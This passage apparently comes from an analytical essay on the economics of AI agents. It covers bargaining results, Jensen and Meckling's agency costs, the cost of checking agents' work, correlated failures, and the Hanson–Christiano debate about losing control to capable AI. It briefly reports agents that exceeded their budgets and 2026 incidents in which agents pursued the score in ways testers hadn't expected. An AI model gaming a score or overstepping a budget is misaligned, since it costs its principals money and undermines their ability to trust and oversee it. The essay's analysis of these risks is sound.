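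The results of bargaining also depend on the agent. Shenzhe Zhu and colleagues (2025) had AI agents haggle over consumer products and found that stronger models got better deals, while weaker ones sometimes overpaid or exceeded their budgets. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues studied more than 180,000 negotiations between agents that people had instructed and found that warmth was consistently associated with better results. If everyone uses an agent, the gains may go to those who can afford the best model or write the best instructions, and the average cost of bargaining doesn't measure how those gains are distributed.

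Agents do better when they buy something whose value they can measure. *Import AI 481* (Clark, 2026) describes a test that gave agents $10, $50 or $200 to spend on computing and data for each of 21 machine-learning tasks. Stronger agents reliably got better results with more money. But each task had a score, which made choosing what to buy easier than choosing a garage.

A forecaster might go further and treat agents as independent traders that keep what they earn. *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents a theory of such an economy. Suppose an AI spends all its money on your products. If you buy nothing from it, you end up with all the money, and if you buy everything from it, you hold only half at any time. Its products must therefore be worth at least twice as much per dollar as your own for you to gain by buying them. The result assumes that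 what a dollar buys never changes. A seller without customers would normally cut its prices, so the theory gives little reason to expect AI to be useless.

Cheaper transactions also don't settle whether firms will grow or shrink. Agents can negotiate with suppliers, which makes it easier to buy from outside, but they can also coordinate a large company's own departments, which makes it easier to keep work inside. The 1987 forecast that computers would move work from firms to markets had the same problem.

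### What delegation costs

A shopping agent that takes the first offer can cost its owner money even if it charges no fee. "Theory of the Firm" (1976), by Michael Jensen and William Meckling, analyses such losses and counts three agency costs. The principal, the person who delegates, pays to monitor the agent. The agent may spend money to guarantee good behaviour, for instance on audited accounts. The residual loss is what the principal still loses because the agent's decisions differ from the best ones for the principal.

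Their main example is an owner who manages his company. While he owns all of it, he bears the full cost of a $1,000 office carpet that only he enjoys. After he sells 90 per cent of the shares, he bears only $100 of that cost, so he buys more carpets. Investors foresee this and pay less for the shares. In this case the share price includes the agency cost, because investors know roughly what managers like.

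The bus company can use the same accounting. Machine prediction with a manager's judgment costs $11 per decision. An AI agent can make the whole decision for $0.50, but a manager has to check its work, which costs $4. After that check there is still a 1 per cent chance of a $1,000 loss, which adds $10 on average. The true cost is $14.50, so the agent would be the more expensive choice even if the company could use it for free.

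Someone forecasting from the $0.50 price with an elasticity of 2 would expect (20/0.5)², or 1,600, decisions for every original one. If they used $14.50 instead, they would expect 1.9. A second agent might also charge $0.50 but cause a loss in only 0.1 per cent of decisions. Its true cost would be $5.50, but a buyer could not tell the two agents apart by price.

Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, build a model of organisations around this comparison. They add the risk of unreliable work, broken rules and a damaged reputation to the cost of the AI, but they also count the errors, absences and departures of human staff. If the managers in the example make a $1,000 mistake in 0.5 per cent of their decisions, their true cost is $16, and the agent is cheaper at $14.50. The model takes the risks as given, so a forecaster still has to estimate them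 separately.

### When the agent gets better

The table again leaves out the managers' own mistakes. It shows what happens as the agent's losses become rarer, with an elasticity of 2. Managers do the checking in every row except the last, where software does it for $0.50.

| Who decides | Chance of a $1,000 loss | Cost of one decision | Decisions, per original decision | Spending on managers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
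| Manager with machine prediction | Ignored | $11.00 | 3.31 | $33.06 |
| Agent | 1% | $14.50 | 1.90 | $7.61 |
| Agent | 0.5% | $9.50 | 4.43 | $17.73 |
| Agent | 0.1% | $5.50 | 13.22 | $52.89 |
| Agent, checked by software | 0.1% | $2.00 | 100 | $0 |

The company switches to the agent once the chance of a loss falls below 0.65 per cent, and at first the managers earn less than before. Below about 0.25 per cent, the company makes so many more decisions that the managers earn more from checking than they used to earn from judging. When software takes over the checking, they earn nothing. The same steady improvement therefore lowers the managers' earnings, then raises them, then lowers them again, so a forecaster who got the direction right at one point would soon be wrong.

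Reliability also costs money. In *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) found that each further gain in computer vision's accuracy, whether from more data, more training or larger models, costs more than the last. The cheapest option for a firm is therefore often to have AI do part of a task and people do the rest. They estimate that individual firms would find it worth automating about 11 per cent of the work that computer vision could affect, measured by pay.

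The share rises sharply when many firms use the same system. Reducing the chance of a $1,000 loss from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent saves an average of $9 per decision, so a bus company that makes 10,000 decisions a year would pay at most $90,000 a year for the improvement. A developer with a thousand such customers could spend up to $90 million a year on it. Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation will often last, but this is less convincing for agents that one developer rents to many firms.

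When many firms share one system, they also share its mistakes. At a 1 per cent loss rate, a company making 10,000 decisions a year expects about 100 losses, or $100,000. If the mistakes are independent, the number will almost always be between 70 and 130, and the company can budget for it. If they instead all come from a single flaw, which has a 1 per cent chance of appearing in any year and spoils every decision when it does, the average annual loss is still $100,000. But the company would lose $10 million in about one year out of 100 and nothing in the others, when the agent would appear to be proven safe.

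Checking one agent's work with another is also less useful when they share flaws. If the first agent gets 10 per cent of decisions wrong and the second catches nine mistakes in ten, 1 per cent of decisions are still wrong. If each agent costs $0.50 per decision, the average cost of a decision, including missed mistakes, is $11, the same as with the manager. But if the second agent is a copy of the first and misses half of the mistakes, the average cost is $51.

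### Does the theory of agents cover AI agents?

Owners usually reduce the residual loss by giving the agent a stake in the result. Suppose careful work costs an employee $20 of effort and lowers the chance of a loss from 5 per cent to 1 per cent. A $500 bonus for avoiding a loss is then just enough to make care worthwhile, because care raises the chance of getting the bonus by 4 percentage points. A company can't offer an AI agent a bonus. The developer can reward careful work during training, but the company has no say in that. The agents in the 2026 incidents also seem to have learned partly to pursue the score.

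Whether principal-agent theory applies to very capable AI is disputed. The economist Robin Hanson argued in 2019 that the literature gives no reason to expect losses to grow as agents become smarter than their principals, the people they work for. He was answering Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who feared that people would gradually lose control to AI systems. Critics replied that economists had hardly modelled agents smarter than their principals, and that small changes in the assumptions often reverse a model's results. Most models also assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take but can't see which one it takes.

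Hanson answered that people could make the same complaints about any economic theory. That is generally true, but the complaint about what the principal knows is more specific. A shareholder knows that a manager might buy a carpet, whereas the people who set up the tests in the 2026 incidents hadn't expected what the agents did. Jensen and Meckling's list of costs still applies to AI agents, but a forecaster can't use their theory to work out the size of the loss.

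### What each version can forecast

| Input that becomes cheap | Can forecast | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | Which workers AI will replace once employers accept its work, and that experts will move to harder questions | When employers will accept the work, and who will check it |
| Transactions | More searching and bargaining, and more small deals | How well agents choose, how sellers respond, and whether firms shrink |
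| Delegation | That checkers will be in demand, and that firms will hand over decisions with cheap mistakes first | How often agents cause losses, and whether their mistakes come together |

Delegation is the best description of an agent, but it is also the hardest to forecast from, since running the agent accounts for only 50 cents of the $14.50. An insurance premium would be a better price to use, because an insurer covering the $1,000 losses would have to include their average cost in the premium. But insurers rely on records of past claims, which don't exist for a new model.
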